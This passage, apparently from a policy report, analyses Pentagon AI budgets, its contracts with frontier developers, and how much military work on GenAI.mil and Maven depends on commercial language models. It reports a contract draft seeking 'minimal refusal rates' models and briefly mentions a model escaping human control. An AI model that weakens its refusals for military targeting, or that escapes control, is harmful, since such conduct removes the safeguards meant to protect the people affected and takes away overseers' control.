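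Congress could also fund the computing program through regular appropriations, but neither chamber's bill appears to provide much for it. In June the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) included $1 billion for DAWG, which matches the regular part of the request. In its summary, the committee promises "maximum support" for applied AI but lists no money for sovereign infrastructure. Later that month the House bill gained language requiring scrutiny of proposed data centers on military bases, according to *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026).

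Senate appropriators went further and moved nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into their regular spending bill. The largest amounts in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* are $40.6 billion for multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for Golden Dome and $5.7 billion for F-35 fighters. That leaves about $13 billion, which would cover less than a third of the $46.0 billion even if it all went to AI infrastructure. The bill also adds $3 billion for DAWG, a small fraction of what the Pentagon wanted.

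Congress had not enacted either bill by early December. A stopgap law was funding the government until December 11, and lawmakers expected another to last until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). A stopgap generally keeps spending at existing levels, which funds established programs but not those that received nothing the year before.

The NDAA was closer to passage. The House had approved its version 216 to 212 in July, but Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version to protest the war with Iran. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that by December 3 Senate Majority Leader John Thune thought the bill could pass if Congress attached it to other legislation. Passing the NDAA would not settle the full-year defense budget, which negotiators had still not agreed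 on.

This is some evidence against lock-in. If Congress already considered military AI indispensable, we might expect appropriators to rescue the computing program as they rescued the munitions contracts. But the war had depleted missile stocks, and the Senate committee objected to one-time funding in general, not to AI. Democrats opposed the NDAA over Iran. The request's failure so far shows that Congress ranks AI computing below missiles in a tight budget, but it doesn't show that Congress would accept a halt.

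### How much could reach frontier developers

Without the drones, the 2027 request comes to $48.9 billion:

46.0 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 48.9

Computing infrastructure makes up 94 percent of that planned spending. The four developers' contracts of July 2025 had a combined ceiling of $0.8 billion, or 1.6 percent of the $48.9 billion.

The 1.6 percent figure only compares scale and is not the developers' share of the Pentagon's AI spending. The ceilings cap payments under two-year contracts that the Pentagon has already signed. The $48.9 billion is a request for 2027 that Congress has not granted, and the Pentagon could spread any money it received over several years. The ceilings also leave out money that reaches developers indirectly, for example through Palantir.

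Three parts of the request could plausibly pay for frontier models. The pace-setting projects might, since a language model could help write the intelligence reports they are meant to automate. The classified deterrence money might also pay for some models. So might the $12.3 billion for operations, because the Pentagon usually pays for services and running costs from such accounts. These three amounts total $15.2 billion, but developers would probably receive only a small part of it, since data centers also need electricity, staff, networks and repairs.

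Most of the remaining infrastructure money would go to construction companies and suppliers of chips and servers. Nvidia could earn far more from the AI Arsenal than OpenAI. Google sells computing capacity as well as models, so it might profit from the contractor-owned part of the system even if the Pentagon never used Gemini there.

This affects who would lobby against a halt. A large construction program resembles the old iron triangle of Congress, the Pentagon and contractors more than a model license does. Data centers at several sites would give more members of Congress a local project to defend, at least during construction. But the companies might not care equally about every kind of halt. A builder loses little from a training halt once the Pentagon has paid for the data center, while a chipmaker could lose future orders.

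Some purchases of AI software do not appear under an AI heading. Lackey (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that most of the software military commands use is bought through operations and maintenance accounts. The same accounts pay for training and maintenance, and the war with Iran has drained them. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to these commands, so he has a commercial interest in the funding he recommends. His description of the accounts still suggests that a developer could gain many military users without any visible change in the AI budget.

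Official support for AI does not seem to guarantee funding. In June 2026 the president ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Later that month the White House sent Congress an $87.6 billion emergency request, but Lackey found no dedicated funding in it for the software the president had called for. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail about what it would buy.

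How commands spend scarce operations money could eventually be better evidence of their reliance on AI than the large budget requests are. The Navy was already cutting flight hours and training exercises in 2026 because of the war. If a command gave up its AI software to save flight hours, that would show it could manage without the software, at least for a while. A command that cut flight hours to keep the software would be less willing to accept a shutdown of the service.

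### Owning the computers

Government-owned computing would probably make the Pentagon less dependent on individual companies. If the Pentagon ran models in its own data centers, a dispute with a cloud provider could not cut off its access to hardware. It could also run several developers' models on the same chips and move work between them. The publicly stated reasons for the program are mostly about cost and efficiency, but the program would also make it easier for officials to restrict one company.

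Even if the Pentagon owned every chip, it would need a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, to run the model independently. It would also need permission to keep using them. OpenAI's cloud-only arrangement provides neither. A developer that kept control of its weights could still withhold an update or refuse a new use. Open-source models would avoid this problem, but the Pentagon would then have to accept whatever performance they offered.

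The same data centers could make the military more dependent on frontier AI as a technology. A headquarters that rents computing capacity pays more for each additional task, but once the government has bought the chips, another task costs little more than electricity until the chips are fully busy. Managers will also want to show that a $29.5 billion purchase was not a waste. Both pressures encourage units to hand more work to models, and placing computers beside combatant commands would make this easier. In the earlier formula, *s* would rise for a ban on one vendor because substitutes would be easier to run, and *a* would rise because more tasks would rely on models. The Pentagon would therefore lose less from a vendor ban and more from a service shutdown.

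The buildings would be hard to use for anything else, a problem Oliver Williamson called asset specificity. A data center that meets the rules for handling intelligence secrets costs more than an ordinary one, and its extra protections are worth little to a civilian buyer. Scientists could use many of the chips for simulations, but chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. A government that had just paid for the buildings and chips might want a few years of use before it agreed to switch them off.

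The effect on a training halt is harder to predict. With its own chips and permanent rights to existing models, the Pentagon would have less to lose from a halt and less reason to rescue the companies. But the Pentagon's plan also includes a "strategic training core". This could mean adapting existing models to military data, which usually takes far less computing than creating a frontier model. It could also mean training large models from scratch, which would give the government its own training program to protect.

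The hardware could do either. If each chip performed, say, 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a thousand of them would take about 29 days to reach 10^24 operations, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. A fleet costing tens of billions of dollars would contain many times that many chips, in buildings that foreign inspectors could not enter. A program meant to free the Pentagon from its suppliers could therefore make an international halt harder to verify, even if it made a domestic halt easier to bear.

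## What did the 2025 contracts commit the Pentagon and the developers to?

When the Pentagon signed its 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, it committed a total of about $8 million, 1 percent of the agreements' combined $800 million ceiling. The developers promised prototypes, briefings, joint exercises and forecasts about future models, and OpenAI later agreed to place engineers with military units. The Pentagon could easily withdraw the money but might struggle to replace some of the developers' help.

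### Ceilings and obligations

OpenAI's award came first. The Pentagon's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* lists a prototype agreement with a "value" of $200 million, to develop frontier AI for both warfighting and office work. It was an other transaction agreement, a flexible kind of contract that is exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. The Pentagon obligated $1,999,998 of research money at signing:

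1,999,998 ÷ 200,000,000 ≈ 0.01, or 1 percent

The other 99 percent was optional. If OpenAI had delivered a planning assistant that officers disliked, the Pentagon could have ordered nothing more, and OpenAI would have had no claim to the remaining $198 million. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* pointed out that the Pentagon would spend the full $800 million only if it used every option in all four agreements.

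The other three awards followed a month later. The Pentagon's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* gives the same value and initial obligation for Anthropic, Google and a company called AIQ Phase LLC. AIQ Phase almost certainly signed for xAI, since CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI that day.

HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a commercial copy of the federal contract record, shows that by March 31, 2026, officials had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year and raised its recorded value by only one dollar, to $1,999,999. By then OpenAI had signed an amendment allowing its models on classified networks, but the record shows no money for that work. The Pentagon may have paid for it through another contract or a classified budget, or may not have paid yet.

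These agreements are hard to trace. Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that they are exempt from disclosure on USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending site. The main alternative was the Federal Procurement Data System, but the Trump administration has been phasing out anonymous access to it.

In October 2025 US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on computer networks, signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI for "AI platform training". HigherGov's *HB00012690001* shows that the command obligated the entire $3.5 million at the start, 75 percent more than the recorded obligation under the best-known agreement, which has a $200 million ceiling.

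### What the money is worth to each side

OpenAI reported revenue of $10 billion a year in June 2025, according to Breaking Defense. At that rate, the $2 million obligation equaled less than two hours of revenue. The full ceiling, spread over two years, would have added $100 million a year, or 1 percent of revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown since then, so the share is now smaller.

The sums matter even less to Google, whose parent company takes in hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The full ceiling would supply at least a tenth of a company's revenue only if that revenue were $1 billion a year or less. Of the four companies, only xAI, founded in 2023, might have been that small when it signed.

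The Pentagon also has little money at stake, since the combined ceiling is less than a tenth of one percent of its roughly trillion-dollar annual budget. Either side could therefore end the agreements without financial harm. If officials ever try to protect a developer from a halt, they are unlikely to be doing so to preserve this income.

The awards may be worth more to the companies as a way into a larger market. OpenAI launched a government business on the day of its award (OpenAI, 2025), and xAI did the same when it won its own. In September 2026, OpenAI offered governments half-price usage and free licenses, which normally cost $15 per user per month. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes the offer as a multi-year agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies.

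For an agency with 100,000 users, the free licenses would be worth $18 million a year, nine times what the Pentagon obligated to OpenAI in June 2025. OpenAI can waive such fees, so it does not depend on them. The agencies may become more dependent on OpenAI, because their staff will be used to its products by the time the discount ends and the price can rise.

### Information in both directions

In September 2026 The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that it had obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* shows that the agreements cover much more than software.

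All four contracts have a provision on sharing information. The companies may receive test data based on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they comment on those plans, brief officials on how their models perform, and predict how frontier AI will develop. Google also agreed to describe how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations so that participants can practice making decisions.

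The stated aim is "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for work such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. For example, if a developer learned that its model confuses two classes of ship in intelligence reports, it could use the Pentagon's test data to find the cause and fix the problem in the next version.

This is some evidence that the Pentagon is buying future models as well as current ones, which would give officials a reason to oppose a training halt. But refinement can also mean adapting an existing model. The agreement Scher and colleagues proposed would permit small training runs, so some of this work could continue during a halt.

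The developers also agreed to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models. According to the contracts, such forecasts help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the forecasting. In her view, the companies' forecasts to date have been short on evidence and too focused on an AI arms race and speculative "existential" risks.

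The forecasts could make officials more or less willing to support a halt. Officials who hear that the next model will give a rival a decisive advantage will raise their estimate of *g*, the value of further progress in the earlier formula, and see more to lose in a halt. If they hear that the model might escape human control, they will raise their estimate of *b*, the safety benefit, and see more to gain. The agreements therefore give companies that would suffer from a halt a regular chance to influence both estimates.

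The Pentagon could easily cancel the seminars and exercises, since universities and consultants can run similar ones. Early information about unreleased models would be harder to replace, because only the developers have it. A training halt would make much of that information unnecessary, since there would be fewer new models to predict.

### Engineers in military units

Later versions of the agreements added deliverables, but the government redacted their descriptions. The most visible change is in OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026. It provides for company engineers to help government staff install and use the system, and allows those engineers to be deployed to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands.

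This term could create more dependence than the briefings do. An engineer who spends six months at a headquarters learns which databases its planners use, where the model makes mistakes and how to work around them. This knowledge is another example of what Oliver Williamson called specific assets. If OpenAI withdrew her, another company could supply a comparable model within days, but its engineer would have to learn all of this from scratch.

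The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found some support for this concern in its report *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Officials who manage some of the most sophisticated AI systems in GAO's sample said that the quality of a vendor's service affects results more than the quality of its algorithms. The sample covered only 13 purchases at four agencies, and GAO did not choose it to represent the whole government.

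The amendment allows such postings but does not show how many engineers OpenAI has sent, or where. A few visiting advisers would create little dependence, and the Pentagon could have its own staff learn the work alongside them. The engineers could stay if only training were halted, but they would have nothing to run if the service were shut down.

The amendment also has a section on "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release the two companies' classified agreements, so their classified work may still include oversight.

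Amendments can expand a developer's work with the Pentagon without raising the contract's maximum value, but either side can refuse them, even after signing an earlier agreement. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, intelligence agencies could not use the company's models without "a follow-on modification". Anthropic refused to sign an amendment for classified networks unless the amendment prohibited certain uses.

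### The dispute over refusals

Developers train their public models to refuse some requests. ChatGPT's consumer version, for example, will not help a user decide which enemy fighters to hit first with drone strikes. One of the released papers suggests that the Pentagon wanted a version that refused less often.

A version of OpenAI's contract labeled P00003 calls for work on "OpenAI Mission Models". It defines these as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. OpenAI and the government recorded OpenAI's agreement to P00003 in a separate document dated February 6, 2026.

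OpenAI says that the released paper was an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI rejected the phrase, and that the Pentagon removed it before the two sides signed. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was labeled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that this document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation, and days after that said the document was not the final version. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon provided the final text. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted everything beneath it. Separately, The Intercept sued OpenAI over copyright in 2024.

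OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording, so the paper is good evidence of what officials wanted but weaker evidence of what OpenAI accepted. The Pentagon's denial covers only active contracts, so it could be true even if an earlier version included the phrase. OpenAI goes further and says it never agreed to such language.

Special models could increase vendor dependence. If a command built its procedures around a model that rarely refused, it could not simply switch to a competitor's public model. The competitor would first have to make and test a military version. The Pentagon could limit this dependence by asking several companies for military versions, if they were willing to make them.

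### From prototype to production

The Pentagon can follow a successful prototype with a production contract, and it can skip a new competition if it chose the company competitively for the prototype. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* allows this even if officials did not mention it when they invited proposals. The production contract can cover maintaining the prototype or expanding its use, so it suits software as well as hardware.

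The four developers appear to meet the competition requirement, since HigherGov lists all of their awards as competed. The Pentagon itself decides whether a project has succeeded. If the follow-on contract is likely to cost more than $100 million, a senior official such as Emil Michael must also state in writing that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives, and notify the defense committees in Congress.

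Such a statement would be better evidence of reliance than a contract's ceiling, because a named official would have to assert the military need on a particular date. It would still be imperfect, since officials who want a contract have a reason to call it essential.

The Navy used this route on the day the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award. Its Military Sealift Command gave the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton a contract worth up to $96 million to install and maintain wireless networks for civilian mariners. The command did not hold a competition because the work followed a prototype project. The Pentagon listed an immediate obligation of $30 million, although the Navy and the company had not yet settled the final terms.

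HigherGov still listed OpenAI's agreement as a prototype at the end of March 2026. No production award to any of the four developers is publicly known, but disclosure is too patchy to rule one out.

The Pentagon amended the prototype agreements to use the models in real work, without needing a production contract. The Intercept reports that the prototypes became the basis for AI tools now on classified networks. Serious use can therefore begin before any production award.

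The Pentagon estimated in its notices that all four projects would finish in July 2026, but that date passed without a clear end to them. It extended OpenAI's agreement to June 15, 2027. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* (Anthropic), *HQ08832590013* (Google) and *HQ08832590015* (AIQ Phase) already listed an end date of July 14, 2027, in August 2025. Anthropic also described its agreement as lasting two years when it announced the award. July 2026 was therefore probably a target for the early work, not the end of the agreements.

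A later end date does not guarantee that the relationship will continue. Anthropic's agreement had more than a year left when the Pentagon moved to bar the company in early 2026. OpenAI's extension shows that the Pentagon wanted the option to keep working with the company, but an extension that added one dollar is not evidence that the Pentagon was unable to end the agreement.

### Which commitments would be hard to drop

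Canceling the 2025 agreements would not have ended the military's access to frontier models. When CDAO announced the July awards, it was already giving combatant commands access to commercial models through an Army service run by the company Ask Sage. Other users could access models through Maven and the Pentagon's data platforms. Some of the military's reliance on these models may therefore have begun before the agreements, and some of its later growth may have had other causes.

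The Pentagon also kept adding competing suppliers. On August 31, 2026, it put versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on GenAI.mil alongside Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official as saying that the department would keep building a system meant to avoid vendor lock-in, as it had promised in May. For ordinary office work, having three suppliers should make it easier to end any one agreement.

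Rights to data could matter more than any of the published terms. Suppose analysts spend a year correcting a model's answers and collect 50,000 good examples. If the Pentagon owns the examples, it can use them to test or adapt another company's model, but if the developer controls them, the analysts may have to start again. GAO had found that when the Pentagon lacked the data rights it needed for weapons, its forces were less ready and maintenance cost more. The team managing one part of Maven held a two-day meeting on data rights and still wanted more training.

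The White House budget office has told agencies to include terms on data, intellectual property and vendor lock-in when they buy AI. An other transaction agreement lets the two sides negotiate these terms more freely, which can attract companies that dislike the usual government terms but may also leave the government with weaker rights. The Intercept's account does not cover who owns the data under the four agreements, and the redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge how costly it would be for the Pentagon to leave.

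The main terms of the four agreements do not seem to have determined how dependent the Pentagon became on each company. All four agreements had the same ceiling, the same initial obligation and nearly the same stated purpose, yet at the start of 2026 the Pentagon depended on Anthropic alone for classified work. A forecaster who had seen only the terms would have expected the four companies to be equally easy to replace.

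## How much military work now runs on commercial models?

By September 2026, more than half of the Pentagon's roughly 3 million personnel had tried a commercial AI model on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, and about one in six used one nearly every day. On classified networks, models from at least two developers were running inside the Maven Smart System, which had more than 100,000 users. The military clearly uses these models heavily, but how much it depends on them is harder to establish, because most of the unclassified work is paperwork and much of what Maven does needs no language model.

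### Counting the users of GenAI.mil

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth introduced GenAI.mil to the workforce by email when it opened in December 2025. According to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, staff could use a version of Google's Gemini with controlled unclassified information (government data that is sensitive but not secret).

Six months later, Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported that the platform had 1.5 million daily users, up from 80,000 at its launch. Both numbers probably came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. According to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, he said at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that the department had 80,000 AI users in December and that 1.5 million people now used AI "every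 day."

Michael's deputy, James Mazol, said in September that about 80,000 people were already using generative AI when the second Trump administration took office. They used models built by the Air Force Research Laboratory and other military offices, not GenAI.mil (quoted in Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

Michael's 1.5 million was probably the number of people who had ever tried the platform. That total passed one million within two months of the launch, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. DefenseScoop (2026) reported more than 1.2 million in April and CDAO (2026) more than 1.6 million on June 23, so 1.5 million in mid-June fits the series. Such a total can't fall when people stop using the platform, so the 1.7 million that officials counted in September still includes anyone who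 tried Gemini once in December and disliked it.

The number of prompts, or requests that people type into the models, also makes 1.5 million daily users unlikely. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by late May. That is about 44 prompts per user since December, or two a week. Spread over roughly 115 working days, it comes to

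57,000,000 ÷ 115 ≈ 500,000 prompts a day

The platform could have averaged at most about half a million daily users, even if each sent only one prompt a day, and that number would have had to triple within weeks to reach Michael's figure.

Mazol's estimate is more believable. Of the 1.7 million people who had used GenAI.mil by September 22, he thought about half a million were "power users" who used generative AI nearly every day.

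That same week, the Pentagon's top AI officer gave a weekly user count higher than the total Mazol had just given for the platform's whole history, according to Graham (2026) in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Mazol's figure may have been out of date, since Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, had already reported 1.7 million in early July, and the addition of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August could have attracted new users. Or the weekly figure may have counted visits, or counted a person once for each model. Until the Pentagon explains how it defines a user, the half million is the safer guide to regular use.

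Some people also use the platform because their bosses insist. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that staff could not bring work into the official's office unless they had run it through AI at least once, a rule meant to make them learn. Orders like that raise the user count even when the work doesn't need a model.

### What staff do with it

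Most of the reported uses are office work. Michael's examples included writing a job description and drafting an annual report to Congress, which he said could take five hours of staff time instead of 200. The Pentagon offers its version of ChatGPT for administration, logistics, planning and policy documents, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform*. A source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* predicted that people would mainly make their PowerPoint slides a little faster.

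CDAO claimed in June that staff had cut many tasks "from months to days." But an official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent in September that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude. GenAI.mil had no application programming interface (API), the connection through which other software sends requests to a model. The official could not use GenAI.mil inside an email inbox or build agents with it, and warned the department not to "oversell where we are in the AI journey."

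The complaint about agents seems to contradict the Pentagon's numbers, which are also inconsistent with each other. An official counted 100,000 agents in April, the May 1 press release on the classified agreements put the number in the hundreds of thousands, and two weeks later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress there were over 60,000. The word "agent" probably covers different things. Stanley's examples include one that searches the US Code and one that answers questions about the law of armed conflict, and those could be chat assistants with standing instructions and a set of documents. The official with the home subscription may have meant software that can read messages, open files and carry out a series of steps without supervision.

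Neither the 200 hours nor the 20 minutes is a measurement. Both could be roughly right, because a chat window helps someone with a stack of papers to condense much more than someone whose work is scattered across an inbox and several databases. Neither account includes the time needed to check a model's answer for mistakes.

GenAI.mil has no API, which limits how much the military depends on it. If other military software cannot send it requests, switching it off would leave half a million regular users without a useful tool but would not cause that software to fail.

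This could change. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team already reworking procedures for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. In September, Stanley said the department was reconsidering how to build agents into its work. He also worried about a shortage of computing power. "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me," he said, and he wanted models no larger than each task required.

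### From one classified model to several

The Pentagon rates cloud systems by "impact level." GenAI.mil operates at level 5. Level 6 is for data classified up to secret, and level 7 is for top secret and other highly restricted data.

Claude reached classified networks as part of software the military already used. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that Claude would run within Palantir's platform, in an environment already approved for secret data, so Anthropic did not have to build its own classified service. Claude was still the only frontier model on classified networks in February 2026, when a senior official conceded to Axios that replacing it would be massively disruptive.

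OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on February 9 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil for unclassified work only. A separate contract amendment for classified networks followed on February 27, as the Pentagon was moving to bar Anthropic.

The May 1 agreements covered levels 6 and 7 and were with OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Reflection and Oracle. SpaceX, which took over xAI in February, supplies Grok, and Reflection is a startup that makes open-source models. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, so the eight agreements did not mean eight new models.

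The deals did not mean immediate service. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that OpenAI and SpaceX already had tools in military use. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* reported that it was unclear when the other companies' models would become available on classified networks.

Michael gave the clearest later evidence on September 10, when he told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster than its competitors. He said all of Maven's work had moved off Claude months earlier, along with about 90 percent of classified work overall. Public accounts suggest the following position by December 2026.

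| Company | Unclassified work on GenAI.mil | Classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT running | ChatGPT running in Maven |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Grok running | Grok running in Maven |
| Google | Gemini running | Agreement signed; use unconfirmed |
| Nvidia, Reflection | None reported | Agreements signed; use unconfirmed |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | None reported | Agreements signed, probably mainly for computing |
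| Anthropic | None reported | Out of Maven; remaining use due to end by October |

A model that runs in Maven is not necessarily available to everyone with a secret clearance. In late September, Mazol still said the department was "going to" extend frontier models to the general secret and top-secret networks. An intelligence officer may therefore use ChatGPT within Maven while a colleague with the same clearance in another office still drafts secret memos without AI.

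### What Maven does

Before Maven, analysts often spent 16-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat, and staff then had to combine what they saw with information from other systems, sometimes on eight unconnected screens. Stanley describes how the software changed this in Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, his testimony to a House subcommittee in May. In outline, the process now works as follows:

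1. Maven collects drone video, intercepted signals, commercial data and other information from separate systems.
2. Image-recognition software searches the video and alerts an analyst when it finds an object of interest, such as a vehicle.
3. Analysts and commanders look at the same information on a shared display, which Stanley says extends up to the president.
4. Staff decide whether the object is a target, compare ways to attack it and choose one.
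5. They act on the decision from within the same system.

The second step does not need a language model. Language models are most useful where staff have to work with text or query the data, mainly in the fourth step. For example, a planner might ask which aircraft could reach a radar site before dawn without crossing an ally's flight path. The model could search Maven's data and draft an answer for the planner to check.

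Michael gave a similar example in June. He said people select the targets "independent of AI," and AI then helps them decide when to strike by accounting for the weather and the positions of US and allied forces. This can save resources and reduce the risk of hitting friendly troops. He did not specify which of these calculations a language model performs, and conventional planning software could handle some of them.

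Michael's account is hard to reconcile with how Maven finds objects in video, because software that points analysts toward a vehicle has some influence on what they later call a target. He may have meant the lists of fixed sites that specialists prepare before a campaign. Automated alerts would matter most for mobile targets, which have to be found during the fighting.

### Maven in the war with Iran

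The United States relied heavily on Maven in its 2026 war with Iran, which it calls Operation Epic Fury. Stanley said in September that the system had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. He testified in May that coordinating targets across the Middle East had gone from taking weeks to taking hours, and that "targeting timelines" had shrunk from days to seconds. The second claim presumably refers to one step in the process, since a person cannot weigh a strike in seconds.

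These figures come from the officials who run Maven and want money to expand it. They also don't show how many of the 13,000 strikes would have happened without Maven. In 1991, the US-led coalition flew more than 100,000 sorties against Iraq in 43 days without such software. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, so sorties and strikes are not directly comparable, but a large air force could evidently sustain an intense campaign with older methods. Doing so took much more staff work, and Stanley stresses in the comparison with Iraq and Afghanistan that more operations required more people in those wars.

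The contribution of language models is even less certain. The war began at the end of February, so any language model that Maven's users consulted in the first days was almost certainly Claude. But Maven could have done most of what Stanley credits to it, such as combining data and detecting objects, without Claude.

The war seems to have spread the system quickly. Mazol said Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). He attributed the rise partly to the fighting and said the department was extending access further, including to the National Guard. Stanley's May testimony doesn't fit these figures well. He said the number of users had increased fourfold during the war, but put the total at just over 50,000, Mazol's figure for January. Stanley may have been counting only active users or those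 in one region.

Vincent (2026) reported in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that a further expansion of Palantir's licenses took effect on October 1 and that the Marine Corps moved to give more of its personnel Maven accounts. Edwards reported in September that Maven supported logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting.

### If the models were switched off

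No public test shows what would happen if a shutdown removed every frontier language model from military networks tomorrow but left other software alone. Officials' descriptions of the work suggest the effects would vary widely between tasks.

| Work | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Drafting and summarizing on GenAI.mil | Slows; staff write and read for themselves |
| Searching defense policy | Slows if the search needs GenAI.mil; staff consult the documents directly |
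| Detecting objects in drone video | Continues |
| Maven's shared display and data connections | Continue |
| Comparing options for a strike | Slows; planners return to older staff methods |
| Summarizing more text than staff could ever read | Mostly stops |

Reliance would be hardest to undo in the last row. If a model condenses 10,000 messages a day and the analysts can read only 500, then without the model they would have to choose 9,500 to ignore. Some intelligence units plausibly work this way already, though the public descriptions are too general to confirm it.

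For combat tasks, a delay can be as harmful as a stoppage. A mobile missile launcher may move within an hour, so a planning method that takes a day is useless against it, though the same method would still work against a bridge. If language models now save the hours that make strikes on mobile targets possible, losing the models would end those strikes, even though people could still do every step by hand.

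Older methods can also disappear. One small example is GAMECHANGER, a separate Pentagon application that searched more than 50,000 defense policy documents. In June the Pentagon moved that function to GenAI.mil and ended support for the old version. Stanley said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyze data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The US command in Europe has replaced its older shared picture of operations with Maven. If the Pentagon has shut the old systems down and reassigned the people who ran them, a headquarters that lost Maven would have little to go back to.

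However, that would be dependence on Palantir more than on any frontier developer. Maven was running before it included Claude and could presumably run without a language model again.

Removing the language model from Maven might disrupt its users more than its software. About half of them joined after January 2026, so they have probably never worked with a version that lacked one. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* notes that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Without a replacement, they would need to learn methods that many of them had never used. A former military official told Vincent in November that AI, and Maven especially, was "interwoven" throughout military networks, but this is a general impression that doesn't separate language models from other AI.

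The armed forces have their own reason to prepare for an interruption, because enemies may cause one. Early in the war, Iran attacked commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones and missiles, according to Stanley's testimony. A unit trained to fight through such an attack would also cope better with a shutdown ordered from Washington. But the plan Stanley described to Congress would mostly protect access to the models, using portable computers that keep running when a unit loses its connection. If that works, units will get less practice working without AI, and a deliberate shutdown would be harder for them to handle.

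The Pentagon could keep improving its use of AI for years even under a training halt, because it lags so far behind what developers already sell. Michael described the task as catching up with what is "basic in the commercial world." Without a more capable model, the Pentagon could still add an API to GenAI.mil, extend models to the rest of its secret networks and train more of its staff.

Officials nonetheless want newer models. Michael said in September that relying on a model that had fallen behind the frontier would put troops at a disadvantage. A halt that also bound foreign developers would largely answer that concern, but the Pentagon may also plan to train models itself. Stanley told Congress that the planned national computing centers would let the Pentagon train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data, which suggests that the "training core" in its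 computing plans is for more than adapting existing models. If the Pentagon goes ahead with the centers, a training halt would stop one of its own programs.

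## Could the Pentagon stop using a developer it relied on?

The Pentagon removed Anthropic's models from its systems in about seven months in 2026, although Claude had been the only frontier model on its classified networks. It could do this because OpenAI and xAI offered similar models. The removal took longer than planned, and meanwhile one Pentagon agency reportedly began using Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

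### What the two sides disagreed about

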